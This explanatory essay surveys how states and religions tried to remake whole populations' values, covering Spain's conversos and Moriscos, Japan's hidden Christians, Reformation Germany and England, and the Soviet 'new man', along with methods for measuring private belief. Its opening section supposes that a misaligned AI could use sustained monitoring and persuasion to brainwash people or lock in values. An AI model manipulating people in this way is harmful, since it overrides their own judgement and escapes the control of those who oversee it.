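# How well have states and religions remade the values of whole populations, and could an AI do better?

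## What counts as remaking a population's values, and how can anyone tell whether it worked?

States and religious authorities have tried many times to change what whole populations value, through schools, pulpits, propaganda, youth movements and prison camps. They often failed, though not always, and historians and social scientists still argue about many of the cases. Some people who work on artificial intelligence fear that an AI could succeed where rulers failed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that much stronger systems, watching and influencing each person for years, could probably brainwash many people into any ideology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts technology for shaping human preferences among the routes to lock-in, a state of affairs (such as a set of dominant values) that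 nobody can change from within any longer. Amodei has in mind a ruler or a company using such a tool, but a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse, might use the same means.

### Values, and attempts to remake them

A value is a lasting view of what is good, owed or worth wanting. Schwartz (2022) adds that values involve feeling and apply across many situations, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern a particular act or object. The European Social Survey (2023) gives obedience and honesty as examples, since both can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. The conviction that subjects owe their ruler obedience is therefore a value, while wanting to abolish a grain tax is an opinion on one issue, and thinking that last year's harvest was poor is a belief about facts.

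This distinction is hard to draw from many surveys because they ask about trust in officials or support for a party. A shift in those answers may reflect a change in values or only a new estimate of how well the government is doing.

A value-remaking project is a deliberate, organised attempt by a state or religious authority to change the values of a whole population. This excludes unplanned shifts, such as those that happen when people move to cities or grow richer. Ordinary schooling is harder to exclude, because every school passes on some values. Schooling is closer to remaking values when the authority wants to change what people value rather than pass on what most parents already hold, and when pupils may not argue with the lesson. The line is still blurry, because schools built to teach obedience presumably taught children to read as well. Chile's central government expanded primary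 schooling for this purpose in rebel provinces after a civil war in 1859, according to research by Agustina Paglayan quoted in *Education, Indoctrination, and Mass Mobilization in Autocracies* (Tetteh and Edgell, 2024).

Indoctrination is teaching meant to make people accept an official doctrine without weighing it against alternatives. In the late nineteenth century the word was a synonym for education, and it became derogatory only after the First World War (Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues, 2024, *Varieties of Indoctrination*). Re-education is an attempt to replace values that people already hold, often in confinement or after a defeat. It is probably harder than indoctrination, because a forty-year-old prisoner has more convictions to give up than a six-year-old child.

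Authorities centuries apart have used much the same tools. Schools reach nearly every child. Youth movements fill the hours after school and use peer approval to reinforce the doctrine. A monopoly over the media, or in earlier times over the pulpit and the printing press, keeps rival views away from adults. Parades, oaths and compulsory worship make people act out the doctrine in front of one another. Punishment makes open dissent riskier, and confinement separates people from the family and friends who would have kept their old views alive. Rulers have also expelled or killed those who would not change, which shifts the population's overall values without changing any individual's.

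### Four tests of success

"It worked" can mean at least four things, and a project can pass one of these tests while failing another:

- Outward conformity: people say and do what the authority demands, whatever they think.
- Private belief: what people think when there is no penalty for saying it has moved towards the doctrine.
- Persistence: some of the change survives after the pressure that caused it has ended.
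- Transmission: the new values pass to the next generation, through parents or through others.

In the 1950s the social psychologist Herbert Kelman wanted to know when influence produces superficial, temporary change and when it produces change that lasts. He separated compliance, where a person goes along to win a reward or avoid a penalty, from internalisation, where the new view becomes part of the person's own system of values. Between them he placed identification, where a person adopts a view for the sake of a relationship or a group. An attempt to remake people's values can instead train them to comply. Soviet conscripts in the early 1980s spent 90 to 100 minutes of each working day on political instruction, with regular tests, and The Loop's *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats* argues that military service of this sort can make future officials better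 at faking loyalty.

Whether values persist after the pressure ends is a severe and slightly unfair test. The pressure has usually ended because the regime fell or lost a war, and a regime's collapse may itself discredit its doctrine. Researchers have never been able to apply the test to projects that worked well enough to keep their sponsors in power.

Transmission of the official values to children does not depend simply on whether their parents privately believe them. Children whose parents only pretend to hold these values may come to believe them if they hear nothing else, but parents who keep their old convictions may teach them at home and undo the school's work. Worse than failure, the pressure to change can cause backlash, a movement of values or identity away from the official goal.

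### Why measurement is hard

Frightened people give safe answers, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition, which contrasts the preference a person conveys to others with the one that person would express without social or political pressure. Kuran used the idea to explain how regimes that look solid can fall suddenly.

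List experiments partly get around this problem. Researchers show some respondents three harmless statements, show others the same three plus a sensitive one such as "I support the government", and ask everyone only how many statements they agree with. If the average is 1.5 for the short list and 2.2 for the long one, about 70 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell which individuals do. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* describes four such experiments in a web survey in China. Support for the regime was 16 to 22 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than in the list experiments. Self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, so a researcher who compared generations using direct questions could mistake guarded young people for loyal ones. After a regime falls, the incentive may reverse,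 because former believers then have reasons to keep quiet.

Surveys leave out people who have died or moved away. Suppose 700 people in a town of 1,000 accept the official creed and 300 reject it. If the authorities drive out 200 of the 300, the share of believers rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent, although no one has changed their mind. The share would rise by the same amount if those 200 left voluntarily.

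It is also hard to separate the effect of what people learned in class from the effect of how they lived. Citizens of communist East Germany heard for decades that the state should provide for everyone, and they also lived in a state that provided jobs and childcare. If they later favoured a generous state, either the lessons or the experience could explain it. Comparing East Germans with West Germans cannot settle this, because both teaching and living conditions differed between the two countries. Comparing East Germans who had more schooling with those who had less comes closer to isolating the effect of the lessons.

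Elsayed, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) used a regression kink design, which looks for a bend in outcomes at the point where a rule changes how much of something people receive. Using a survey conducted right before reunification, they found that education under the regime had substantially reduced support for democratic capitalism and for joining the West. That early survey provides a baseline for testing whether the effect persisted. The study still doesn't completely isolate the effect of the lessons, because extra schooling also affects people's classmates and job prospects.

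Their study uses a natural experiment. This is an event or rule that researchers did not design but can use to estimate the effect of a treatment, because it exposes similar people to different treatment. Such studies often report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 58 per cent of it.

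### Age, period and cohort

Much of the evidence comes from comparing older people with younger ones, which mixes three effects defined in *Age Period Cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020). An age effect comes from growing older. A period effect, such as that of a war or a financial crash, reaches everyone alive at the time. A cohort effect is a difference between people born at different times that comes from what they lived through rather than from their current age. A lasting effect of a regime's schools on their pupils' values would be a cohort effect.

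Suppose a regime once taught obedience intensively, but its schools later taught it less and eventually stopped. Researchers survey the population twice, thirty years apart, asking whether obedience is among the most important things a child can learn. The invented figures show the share who agree.

| Year of birth | Survey in 1990 | Survey in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 (intensive lessons) | 80% (aged 60) | not surveyed |
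| 1960 (some lessons) | 60% (aged 30) | 60% (aged 60) |
| 1990 (no lessons) | not surveyed | 40% (aged 30) |

The 1990 survey alone cannot show whether the lessons worked or whether people come to value obedience as they age. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* explains that age and generation coincide perfectly in a single survey.

With the 2020 survey included, two explanations fit all the numbers equally well. The views of people born in 1960 have not changed in thirty years, so the lessons may have fixed each generation's views for life. But it could also be that thirty years of ageing add 20 points, while a general loosening of society between 1990 and 2020 took 20 points off everybody. In that case the 1960 group stayed level because the two changes cancelled out, and the lessons had no effect.

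More data of the same kind would not help, because age equals survey year minus birth year, so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two constant. Bell concludes that no mechanical solution exists. Researchers have to make an assumption about at least one of the effects and defend it on grounds outside the data, and methods said to need no assumption contain a hidden one. Pew, for example, analyzed nearly 60 years of American data with a statistical model that treats generation and survey year as separate groupings. It found that younger generations' lower marriage rate was a real generational difference, while an apparent generational gap in moving house disappeared. Pew acknowledges that the assumptions behind such a model may not always hold.

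But the ambiguity affects only straight-line trends. If people who started school just after a new textbook arrived answer differently from people one year older, neither ageing nor the general mood can easily explain such an abrupt difference. Natural experiments with a sharp date or cut-off are therefore stronger evidence than broad comparisons of old and young.

### Measuring the effort

Researchers can record what regimes do more easily than they can measure its effects. The largest attempt to record what regimes do is the Varieties of Indoctrination dataset, or V-Indoc. Neundorf and colleagues contacted about 24,000 education specialists, of whom 760 completed the survey in 2022. They rated schools and media in their countries of expertise for each year from 1945 to 2021, together covering 160 countries. The median number of experts rating a country in a given year was five, though some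 countries had only one. A statistical model adjusts for experts who read the scales differently or make more mistakes.

Neundorf and colleagues define indoctrination as a deliberate, regime-led process of forming citizens who support the regime's values, principles and norms, comply willingly and stay loyal in a crisis. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes democracies that encourage pupils to criticise. They suggest that anyone who prefers the narrower sense can use only the dataset's indicator of critical discussion in class.

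The dataset measures the potential for indoctrination separately from its content. In schools, potential depends on central control of the curriculum and textbooks, control over teachers (for instance, whether they can lose their jobs for political reasons) and the effort put into political education. Content is measured on a democratic scale, which covers the ideology in the curriculum and the room for differing views, and a patriotic scale, which covers things like flags, anthems and national stories in language lessons. On an index of potential from 0 to 1, North Korea scored 0.932 in 2021 and China 0.866, but Norway scored 0.566, above the world average and many autocracies. A state can have the means to deliver a uniform message without using them to deliver an authoritarian one.

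None of these scores measures whether indoctrination succeeded. *Varieties of Indoctrination (V-Indoc)*, an earlier working paper by Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues (2023), describes its subject as the regime's "intention to treat", a phrase from medical trials, where doctors may prescribe a drug that the patient never takes. The paper assumes that stricter control makes indoctrination more effective, but the dataset does not test this. Teachers do not always teach what the ministry prescribes. Gvirtz and Beech, whose work the 2024 article cites, studied pupils' notebooks from Argentina in the 1970s and found that teachers in a highly centralised system dropped some official themes and resisted the ideological ones.

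Linking the scores to behaviour helps only in part. Tetteh and Edgell compared autocracies between 1950 and 2019 and found less mobilisation for democracy where schools had more potential for indoctrination. They suggest that the lessons may persuade people, that people may assume the lessons have persuaded everybody else, or that people may read heavy propaganda as a sign of the regime's strength and stay at home out of fear. The study did not test these explanations directly. Only the first involves a change in private belief, so low mobilisation is evidence of outward conformity but not necessarily of persuasion. The same uncertainty surrounds Russia, where V-Indoc data show a renewed centralisation of schooling since the 2000s. Re: Russia, an outlet that analyses Russian politics, still considers the key question to be how far Russians have internalised the official ideology.

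V-Indoc also leaves out youth movements, workplaces and private religious schools without public funding. It begins in 1945, so it doesn't cover the churches of early modern Europe, the first decades of Soviet rule or Nazi Germany.

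## Did early modern rulers and churches turn imposed religion into belief?

Between about 1400 and 1700, rulers in Europe and Japan ordered whole populations to take up one religion or give up another. The authorities usually wanted their subjects to accept both a religion's factual claims, such as what happens after death, and its views of what people owe God and one another. Nobody ran surveys, so historians work from court files, church inspections and petitions, most of which officials or clergy wrote. Historians can learn more about private belief from what people did when they could leave the country or when the official religion changed.

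### Spain's converts from Judaism

In 1391 an archdeacon in Seville incited a massacre of the city's Jews. The violence spread, and many Jews in Castile and Aragon accepted baptism to stay alive. Preaching campaigns brought more conversions, as did a forced public debate at Tortosa, after which many of Aragon's rabbis converted. Garcia-Arenal (2013) finds in *Creating Conversos* that very few Jews were left to expel by 1492, when Ferdinand and Isabella expelled them. Spain instead had a huge population of converts, whom historians call conversos. The pressure had largely succeeded in producing outward conformity.

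Historians have long disagreed about whether the conversos, Spain's Jewish converts to Christianity, believed in their new religion. The crown founded the Inquisition in 1478, at first mainly to catch converts who practised Judaism in secret. According to Commentary's *Old & New Christians*, modern historians generally accepted that most fifteenth-century converts were secret Jews. Haim Beinart wrote of a long and faithful resistance, while Yitzhak Baer gave a more mixed picture. Benzion Netanyahu then argued the opposite, using Hebrew sources in a 1966 book to show that Jewish communities in Spain and abroad no longer counted the conversos as Jews. He later concluded that by the end of the century they had all become good Christians. On his account, as The New York Review of Books summarises it, secret Judaism was negligible until the Inquisition revived it, which would be a case of backlash.

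Neither side has good measurements. Inquisitors asked the same questions in trial after trial and judged the answers by the prisoner's ancestry. Someone who rejected images of the saints might count as a secret Jew, a secret Muslim or a Lutheran, depending on the family, and ordinary habits of cooking and washing could count as heresy. The Hebrew sources are biased too, because a rabbi who declared a convert lost to Judaism was often settling a question of law. *Reconsidering Converso History* (2019) reports that some of Netanyahu's conclusions are no longer widely accepted. Garcia-Arenal concludes that Netanyahu was wrong to call every converso a Christian and every trial a fiction, but right that ancestry shaped what the inquisitors saw.

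Portugal's king forced the country's Jews to be baptized in 1497, and about a century later Portuguese conversos founded an openly Jewish community in Amsterdam. Those who left were presumably the most attached to Judaism, so they were not typical of conversos, but some families had clearly passed on a Jewish identity for several generations.

Spanish society also failed to reward sincere conversion. In 1449 Toledo drew up the first "purity of blood" statute, which kept people of Jewish descent out of office. Many Christians came to think that baptism could not cleanse a convert's blood, so even a devout great-grandchild of converts could be a suspect.

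### The Moriscos and the crown's verdict

The conversion of Spain's Muslims went worse. Decrees between 1502 and 1526 made baptism compulsory, and the converts became known as Moriscos. *The expulsion of the Moriscos from the Catalan Countries* (Ardit, 2009) covers Valencia, where they made up about 30 per cent of the population. During a revolt there in 1519–1523, rebels forcibly baptised many Muslims because those Muslims had fought for their lords. A board of theologians ruled in 1525 that these baptisms were valid. The authorities then gave the converts forty years to adapt but put little money or enthusiasm into preaching, and the great majority stayed loyal to Islam.

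A North African jurist had already given religious approval to this kind of preference falsification. His ruling, the Oran fatwa, permitted Muslims to attend Mass, wear Christian symbols and baptise their children if they were coerced and did not intend to abandon Islam (Mundzira et al., 2025, *The Oran Fatwa*).

Between 1609 and 1614 the crown gave up on the Moriscos and expelled them. Vincent (2022), in *La diaspora des morisques d’Espagne, 1609‑1614*, puts their number at 250,000 to 280,000, while Jónsson (2007), in *The expulsion of the Moriscos from Spain in 1609–1614*, gives 300,000 and agrees that they had mainly kept to Islam. Almost all of those who went to North Africa lived as Muslims again. The Christianity imposed on them clearly seems not to have lasted, although exiles in a Muslim country had good reasons to live as Muslims whatever they believed.

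The crown's verdict was too sweeping, however, because it expelled people largely by descent. *Los moriscos que no salieron* (Dadson, 2009) collects protests from the Moriscos' neighbours. The chief magistrate of Badajoz wrote that the city's Moriscos lived as Christians and spoke only Spanish. The parish priest of Alcántara, himself an inquisitor, reported that local families had converted about four hundred years earlier and behaved like everyone else. Jaén asked to keep the ten or twelve households in which a Morisco had married a woman from an Old Christian family, saying that experience showed such wives made Christians of their husbands and children.

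In February 1610 the king exempted Moriscos whom the bishops certified as good Christians. The bishop of Córdoba interpreted the exemption generously, which annoyed the marquis in charge of the expulsion in Andalusia. Some of the protesters had an interest in the outcome (Cáceres said openly that it needed the labour), but their letters are too specific to dismiss. Dadson calculates that about 40 per cent of Moriscos escaped expulsion if Spain had half a million in 1609, as some historians suggest. If the total was lower, far fewer escaped.

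Most Valencian Moriscos lived in their own villages and had little daily contact with Christians. The old Morisco families of Castile lived among Christians and sometimes married them, and many of them seem to have come to believe in the religion imposed on them.

### What the Inquisition left behind

The Inquisition lasted until 1834 and tried many people with no Jewish or Muslim ancestry. Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, asked whether the places where it was most active still differ from others. They gathered 67,521 trial records and linked 57,924 to present-day municipalities. They measured the Inquisition's intensity in each place as the share of years with surviving records in which it tried at least one local person. They preferred this to a count of trials because they think the Inquisition, which held only about 380 trials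 a year in all of Spain, worked mainly through fear.

They then compared these figures with surveys from 2000 to 2015. Where intensity was one standard deviation higher, people attended church 1.3 to 3.7 per cent more often. Their trust in other people was 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations lower, enough at most to move someone from the median to about the 48th percentile. Education was also lower, and so was income, which they estimated from the brightness of lights at night.

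No local figures on faith or trust exist from before 1478, so Drelichman and colleagues used substitutes to test whether the Inquisition simply chose places that were already devout or poor. Heavily policed places had produced fewer prominent religious figures before 1480. They were also richer, to judge by their hospitals, most of which dated from the early sixteenth century. Inquisitorial intensity was five times higher in places that had a hospital. When the researchers controlled for hospitals, the link with trust held up, but the link with churchgoing fell by about half and became statistically weak. Slightly over half of all municipalities have no recorded trial, and because some records are lost, the researchers cannot always tell whether none took place.

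Churchgoing today is voluntary, so it is a better sign of belief than it was in 1600, but the apparent gain in faith is small and uncertain. The loss of trust is also small but better supported, and the Inquisition did not aim to cause it. Secret denunciation by neighbours and relatives is a plausible cause. The study cannot show whether converts came to believe, because it compares places and does not trace families.

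### Japan's hidden Christians

Japan's rulers wanted to remove Christianity. Catholic missionaries arrived in 1549, and by the early 1600s the country had perhaps 300,000 Christians, mostly in the south-west. Many had not converted freely. Ōmura Sumitada, a lord who wanted Portuguese trade, accepted baptism and in the 1570s pressed his subjects to follow. In 1614 the Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, banned Christianity nationwide and ordered the missionaries out.

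Over the following decades officials built a thorough system for detecting Christians. Every household needed a Buddhist temple to certify that it was not Christian. Neighbouring households, usually in groups of five, answered for one another's conduct, and public notices offered silver to informers. In Nagasaki and some other areas, residents had to tread on an image of Christ or Mary every year. Interrogators learned to prefer public renunciations to executions, which might create martyrs, and the authorities watched the descendants of former Christians for generations.

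Almost everyone in Japan outwardly obeyed the ban on Christianity, and in most of the country the religion disappeared in private as well, so far as anyone can tell. But in March 1865 a group of villagers from Urakami visited a new church that French priests had built for foreigners in Nagasaki, and told Father Bernard Petitjean that they shared his faith. Tens of thousands of hidden Christians turned out to live in the region. The ban was still in force, and the government exiled more than 3,000 people from Urakami before it took down the notices against Christianity in 1873.

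These communities had managed without priests for over two centuries. Laymen performed baptisms and kept the calendar of feasts. Families learned prayers by heart, including Latin and Portuguese words that few of them understood. After treading on the holy image, some believers went home and recited a prayer of contrition. This let them conform in public without giving up their faith, much as the Oran fatwa had for the Moriscos.

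The hidden Christians' religion changed a good deal. A sacred narrative from their communities, *The Beginning of Heaven and Earth*, places Mary in Luzon, in the Philippines, and turns Pontius Pilate into two men. After 1865 many hidden Christians joined the Catholic Church, but many others kept their ancestors' practices. The historian Miyazaki Kentarō has argued that these practices had become a Japanese folk religion with little Christian doctrine.

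The Japanese case therefore includes both a success and a failure. Some of these villagers' ancestors had become Christians under pressure from their lords, and within two or three generations their families held the faith firmly enough to risk death for it. The shogunate wiped out Christianity in most places. Where whole villages had been Christian, it could not stop the villagers from passing on their faith, but it changed what they passed on by cutting them off from priests and books.

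### Lutheran Germany and the argument over failure

In 1523 Martin Luther wrote that rulers could make people obey with their mouths and hands but could not compel the heart. Strauss explains in *Capturing Hearts and Minds in the German Reformation* how the riots and peasant revolts of the mid-1520s changed the reformers' practice. The reformers adopted Aristotle's theory that repeated actions become habits and that habits form character, so they started with young children. Luther's colleague Philip Melanchthon set out the psychology behind this in a textbook of 1540 and thought the will especially open to training. The main tool was the catechism, a short summary of the faith that children repeated until they knew it by heart.

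Church and state officials inspected the parishes to see how well religious teaching was working, and their reports are the closest thing to a survey from the period. In *Luther's House of Learning* (1978), Gerald Strauss concluded from these reports that a century of Protestant teaching had changed ordinary people's religious outlook and conduct little or not at all.

Friedrichs (1982), in *Whose House of Learning?*, thought historians would find Strauss's argument hard to refute, although he noted that Strauss saw the schools largely from the viewpoint of the educated elite. He reports that in 1683 the council of Nördlingen complained that parents took children out of school once they could recite the catechism, before they understood it. In Frankfurt that year, children at compulsory Sunday lessons became so disorderly that the preachers asked for soldiers. Many children also attended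 unlicensed schools. Friedrichs estimated from partial figures that these schools may have taught about 570 pupils in Braunschweig in 1673.

James Kittelson replied with reports from the countryside around Strasbourg, where he found that the reformers had done much better. In 1992 Geoffrey Parker surveyed Protestant Europe and found both successes and failures. Critics also objected that inspectors were looking for faults. An inspector who wrote a page about each of two unruly parishes and a line about each of eight orderly ones would leave a file mostly about disorder, even though most of the parishes were orderly. Strauss also judged the reformers by their own goal of transforming human character, which hardly any church has achieved.

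Some of the evidence falls between the two positions. *Basel's Rural Pastors as Mediators of Confessional and Social Discipline* (Burnett, 2000) cites a 1601 inspection in the villages of Basel, a Protestant but not Lutheran city. One pastor said that his congregation still recited the Ten Commandments in the old wording, while another reported some success in teaching the new version to the young. That may be a small cohort effect, though only in what people could recite. Burnett also cites Bernard Vogler's work on the Palatinate, where most people conformed outwardly but had not necessarily adopted Protestant values.

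The Lutherans did best at making their religion last. Burnett notes that when some German rulers later tried to impose Calvinism, a stricter form of Protestantism, their subjects could resist vigorously. The ruler of Brandenburg became a Calvinist in 1613, a crowd rioted in Berlin two years later, and most of his subjects remained Lutheran. People who might have done poorly in a catechism test were still willing to defend the church they had grown up in. Strauss's evidence is about knowledge and conduct, so it is a poor measure of that loyalty.

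### England after 1559

England changed its official religion repeatedly within one lifetime. Henry VIII broke with Rome in 1534, Edward VI's government made the church Protestant, Mary I restored Catholicism, and Elizabeth I's parliament made the church Protestant again in 1559. Eamon Duffy, in *The Stripping of the Altars* (1992), and Christopher Haigh, in *English Reformations* (1993), argued that the old religion had been popular and that most people had not asked for a new one. Yet John Bossy estimated that by 1603 only about 40,000 Catholics, around 1 per cent of the population, openly refused to attend the Protestant church. Other Catholics attended to avoid the fines, so the true number was higher, but Catholics were clearly a minority.

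Haigh attributes much of the change to the supply of clergy. Early in Elizabeth's reign, many parishes still had priests who had served under Mary, and these priests preserved what they could of the old ceremonies. As they died, university-trained Protestants replaced them. Catholic missionaries began to arrive from the Continent in 1574, but they concentrated on gentry households, and many poorer Catholics were left without a priest. Haigh still doubts that the Protestant preachers convinced most people of their central doctrine. Many villagers went to church and disliked the pope, but they continued to think that a decent life would get them to heaven, which the preachers expressly denied.

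Duffy gives more weight to habit and the passing of time. In *The Voices of Morebath* (2001) he followed a Devon village whose priest, Christopher Trychay, served from 1520 to 1574, through every change of religion. In 1549 the village paid for young men to join a rebellion against the new English Prayer Book. Under Elizabeth, the same priest and his parish settled into using the Prayer Book. Duffy argues that by the end of the 1570s a generation was growing up that had known nothing else and regarded the Catholic past as foreign. Elizabeth reigned for 44 years and Mary for only five, so the outcome depended partly on luck.

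Teaching the young also played a part. *Religious Instruction for Children and Adolescents in the Early English Reformation* (1984) traces the effort back to before Mary's reign, and the Prayer Book of 1552 already provided for apprentices who had not learned their catechism. But nearly everyone, schooled or not, heard the same English services every week for decades. I expect the services mattered more than the lessons, although no one has found a way to separate their effects.

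During the civil war of the 1640s, Parliament banned the Prayer Book and abolished the bishops. Many people signed petitions in defence of both, which Judith Maltby has studied, and John Morrill found that numerous parishes went on using the banned book. These people were keeping, against Parliament's orders, a religion that the state had imposed on their grandparents or great-grandparents. The English project had succeeded on persistence and transmission, and for many people on private belief.

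### Why the change lasted in some places

Ireland shows that laws and fines were not enough. Its parliament passed laws similar to England's in 1560, also under Elizabeth I, but most of the population stayed Catholic. The Protestant church there had few ministers who could preach in Irish and printed no Irish New Testament until the early 1600s. It also came with conquest and settlement by outsiders, which gave people another reason to reject it. Valencia's Moriscos likewise experienced their new religion mostly as a set of demands.

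People could also keep up their old practices more easily when they had whole villages to themselves, as the Valencian Moriscos and the Christians of Urakami did. English Catholics below the gentry usually had no such refuge, nor did the Moriscos scattered among the Christians of Castile. Acceptance probably also helped the new religion take hold. An English family that conformed could become ordinary members of the parish within a generation, whereas Spanish officials kept asking about people's ancestors.

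England's rulers also had an easier task. Villagers there kept their church building, their Bible and most of the Christian calendar, while Muslims in Valencia had to give up their entire religion and much of their way of life. These differences overlap, and a handful of countries is too few to show which mattered most.

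## Did the Soviet Union produce its "new man"?

The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, sought a bigger change than Elizabeth I or the Spanish crown had sought. They hoped to raise people who would put the common good before their own, live without God and treat work as a duty to society. They had about seventy years, and for most of that time they controlled every school and newspaper. The evidence about private belief is better than for any early modern case, because from 1950 researchers could question people who had grown up under Soviet rule.

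### What the new person was meant to be

Leon Trotsky, one of the revolution's leaders, gave the most ambitious description of the new man. In the closing pages of *Literature and Revolution* (1924), he predicted that people would learn to govern their instincts and even their breathing and digestion, and that the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. He also expected society to take over feeding and teaching children, which he considered a heavy burden on the family.

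Trotsky and the Marxist theorist Alexander Bogdanov expected a new morality to follow once society had changed, as Soboleva explains in *The Concept of the “New Soviet Man” and Its Short History* (2017). Trotsky didn't think anyone would need to preach it. The party soon wanted a more definite ideal. By 1928, after a debate in the youth newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, the new man was a convinced Marxist and collectivist, educated, healthy, active in public life and ready to sacrifice himself for future generations.

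In 1961 the Communist Party of the Soviet Union included the *Moral Code of the Builder of Communism* in its new programme. The code's twelve principles include conscientious work, care for public property, mutual aid, honesty, modesty and intolerance of "parasitism" and careerism. Nearly all of them concern what a person owes to others. One calls for mutual respect in the family and attention to bringing up children, a job Trotsky had wanted to take away from parents. None of the principles calls for atheism, although the party was campaigning hard against religion at the time.

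### How the party tried to make him

Soviet children were taught the ideal in class and after school. At about nine they joined the Pioneers, who wore red scarves and promised to live as Lenin had taught, and at fourteen they could move on to the Komsomol, the party's youth league. Both organizations gave their members heroes to copy. The Pioneers had Pavlik Morozov, a village boy who had supposedly denounced his father and been killed for it by relatives. Historians now think the authorities made up much of the story. Adults had Alexei Stakhanov, a miner who in 1935 cut fourteen times his quota of coal in one shift. He had helpers, but newspapers tended not to mention them. Soboleva considers such examples, repeated in novels, paintings and films, the main method of moral teaching from the 1930s to the 1950s.

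Anton Makarenko, a Ukrainian schoolteacher, seemed to prove that a group could remake its members. From 1920 he ran a colony for homeless and delinquent teenagers near Poltava, and later a commune near Kharkov that belonged to the secret police. He divided the teenagers into detachments whose commanders changed regularly. If a member stole or shirked, Makarenko held the whole detachment responsible and let the others deal with the culprit. The teenagers also worked part of each day, and the commune's factory eventually made electric drills and cameras. Many of his pupils seem to have done well, but the best-known account is Makarenko's own novel, and nobody tracked similar teenagers who had gone elsewhere. Unlike pupils at ordinary schools, many of his also had no parents at home to contradict him.

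Adults had a collective too, usually at work. The factory that employed them might also provide their flat and holidays, and from the late 1950s work teams competed for the title of "communist labour" by promising high output and good behaviour at home. Party members had to practise self-criticism. At meetings, and especially during purges, they recounted their lives and faults to colleagues, who then questioned them. Anyone who refused looked guilty, so these confessions are poor evidence of what the speakers believed.

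The authorities also changed what they taught. In 1920 they legalised abortion, and from 1926 either spouse could end a marriage by notifying the register office. In 1936 they banned most abortions and made divorce more expensive, and in 1944 they made divorce harder still and began giving medals to mothers of large families. Stalin turned against equal pay in 1931, and schools brought back exams and strict discipline. A woman born in 1910 could have heard as a teenager that the family would wither away, and as a young mother that it was the foundation of Soviet society. Whether people adopted the Soviet ideal therefore depends on which decade's ideal is meant.

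### What the refugees said

In 1950 and 1951 a team from Harvard questioned Soviet citizens who had ended up in the West because of the Second World War and had refused to go home. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Center Studies Soviet Social System* (1953) reports that the team interviewed more than 600 people and that over 2,800 filled in questionnaires. The interviewers tried to limit each interview to twelve hours over three days. Two of the project's directors, Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer, published the main results in *The Soviet Citizen* (1959).

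The sample was unpromising. *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* (Millar, 1984) points out that the war had disrupted most of these people's Soviet lives ten or more years earlier, and that all of them hoped to stay in the West. The US Air Force paid for the research. Many of the refugees hated the Soviet leaders. According to MIT Libraries' *Year 99* (2011), educated refugees were more inclined to call the Bolsheviks worse than the Nazis, while farmers were more likely to want the Bolshevik leaders put to death.

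Yet many of the same people approved of much of what the state did. They praised free schooling and medical care, and most wanted the state to keep heavy industry. A bookkeeper from Rostov wanted the state to keep the mines, railways and large factories, rent out the smaller factories or give them to cooperatives, and break up the collective farms. A woman from a collective farm near Poltava said essentially the same. The refugees did not want every Western freedom, either. About half thought the government should be able to forbid a meeting held to attack it.

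The biases of the sample make this finding more believable. People who had rejected the Soviet Union and wanted Americans to let them stay had good reason to condemn the whole system, so their approval of parts of it is unlikely to be preference falsification. The sample still can't show how common such approval was inside the country. Millar's view that the project has held up rests mainly on its agreement with later research. When Stephen White interviewed emigrants in Israel in 1976, he again found near-unanimous support for state-owned heavy industry and private farming.

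It is less clear that Soviet teaching produced these views. A refugee could want free medical care because it had been useful, and British voters, who had no Soviet schooling, elected a government in 1945 that nationalised the coal mines and the railways. An old Russian habit of relying on the tsar doesn't seem to explain the views either. Alice Rossi, who analysed the Harvard material by age, found that support for a large state role was lowest among the oldest and most traditional refugees and higher among the young.

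That could have been an effect of age. The Soviet Interview Project, which Millar directed in the 1980s, provides a partial check because it questioned thousands of people who had emigrated to the United States more recently. Donna Bahry and Brian Silver found that the younger and better educated of these emigrants tended to be more critical, so youth alone doesn't explain the earlier pattern. The comparison is rough, since the later emigrants were mostly Jewish and had left for different reasons. Still, it suggests that the party instilled Soviet values most successfully in people who grew up under Stalin and had more trouble passing them on to those born later.

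### Diaries and learned speech

Some historians have looked for belief in diaries. In *Revolution on My Mind* (2006), Jochen Hellbeck read diaries from the 1930s whose writers were trying to become better Soviet people. Stepan Podlubny came from a Ukrainian peasant family that had lost its farm because the authorities classed his father as a kulak, or rich peasant. He hid his background, moved to Moscow and found work at the printing plant of *Pravda*, the party newspaper. In his diary he looked for traces of the class enemy in himself and criticized his own weak will. After the police arrested his mother in 1937, he grew much more critical of the regime, though Hellbeck thinks he had no other set of ideas to replace the official one.

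Hellbeck argues that Podlubny and others like him wanted the change for themselves, which in Kelman's terms would be internalisation. Critics replied that Hellbeck underrates fear, since the police did seize diaries and use them as evidence. But Podlubny wrote down the secret that could have ruined him, so it is hard to see his diary as a performance for the police. A bigger problem is that few people kept long diaries of self-examination, and those who did were probably unusually earnest. Other diarists rejected the regime. Andrei Arzhilovsky, a peasant who had already spent years in a camp, filled his diary with scorn for it, and the police shot him in 1937.

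Stephen Kotkin's *Magnetic Mountain* (1995) sets aside the question of sincerity and describes how workers learned what he calls "speaking Bolshevik" in Magnitogorsk, a steel city that the state built from nothing in the 1930s. They described themselves in official terms, as shock workers or as backward peasants who had improved, because managers and officials dealt with them in those terms. A man who wanted a better room had to ask for it in this language and act as if he believed what he said, whether or not he did. Kotkin also thinks that many people believed much of it, partly because they had little else to compare their lives with.

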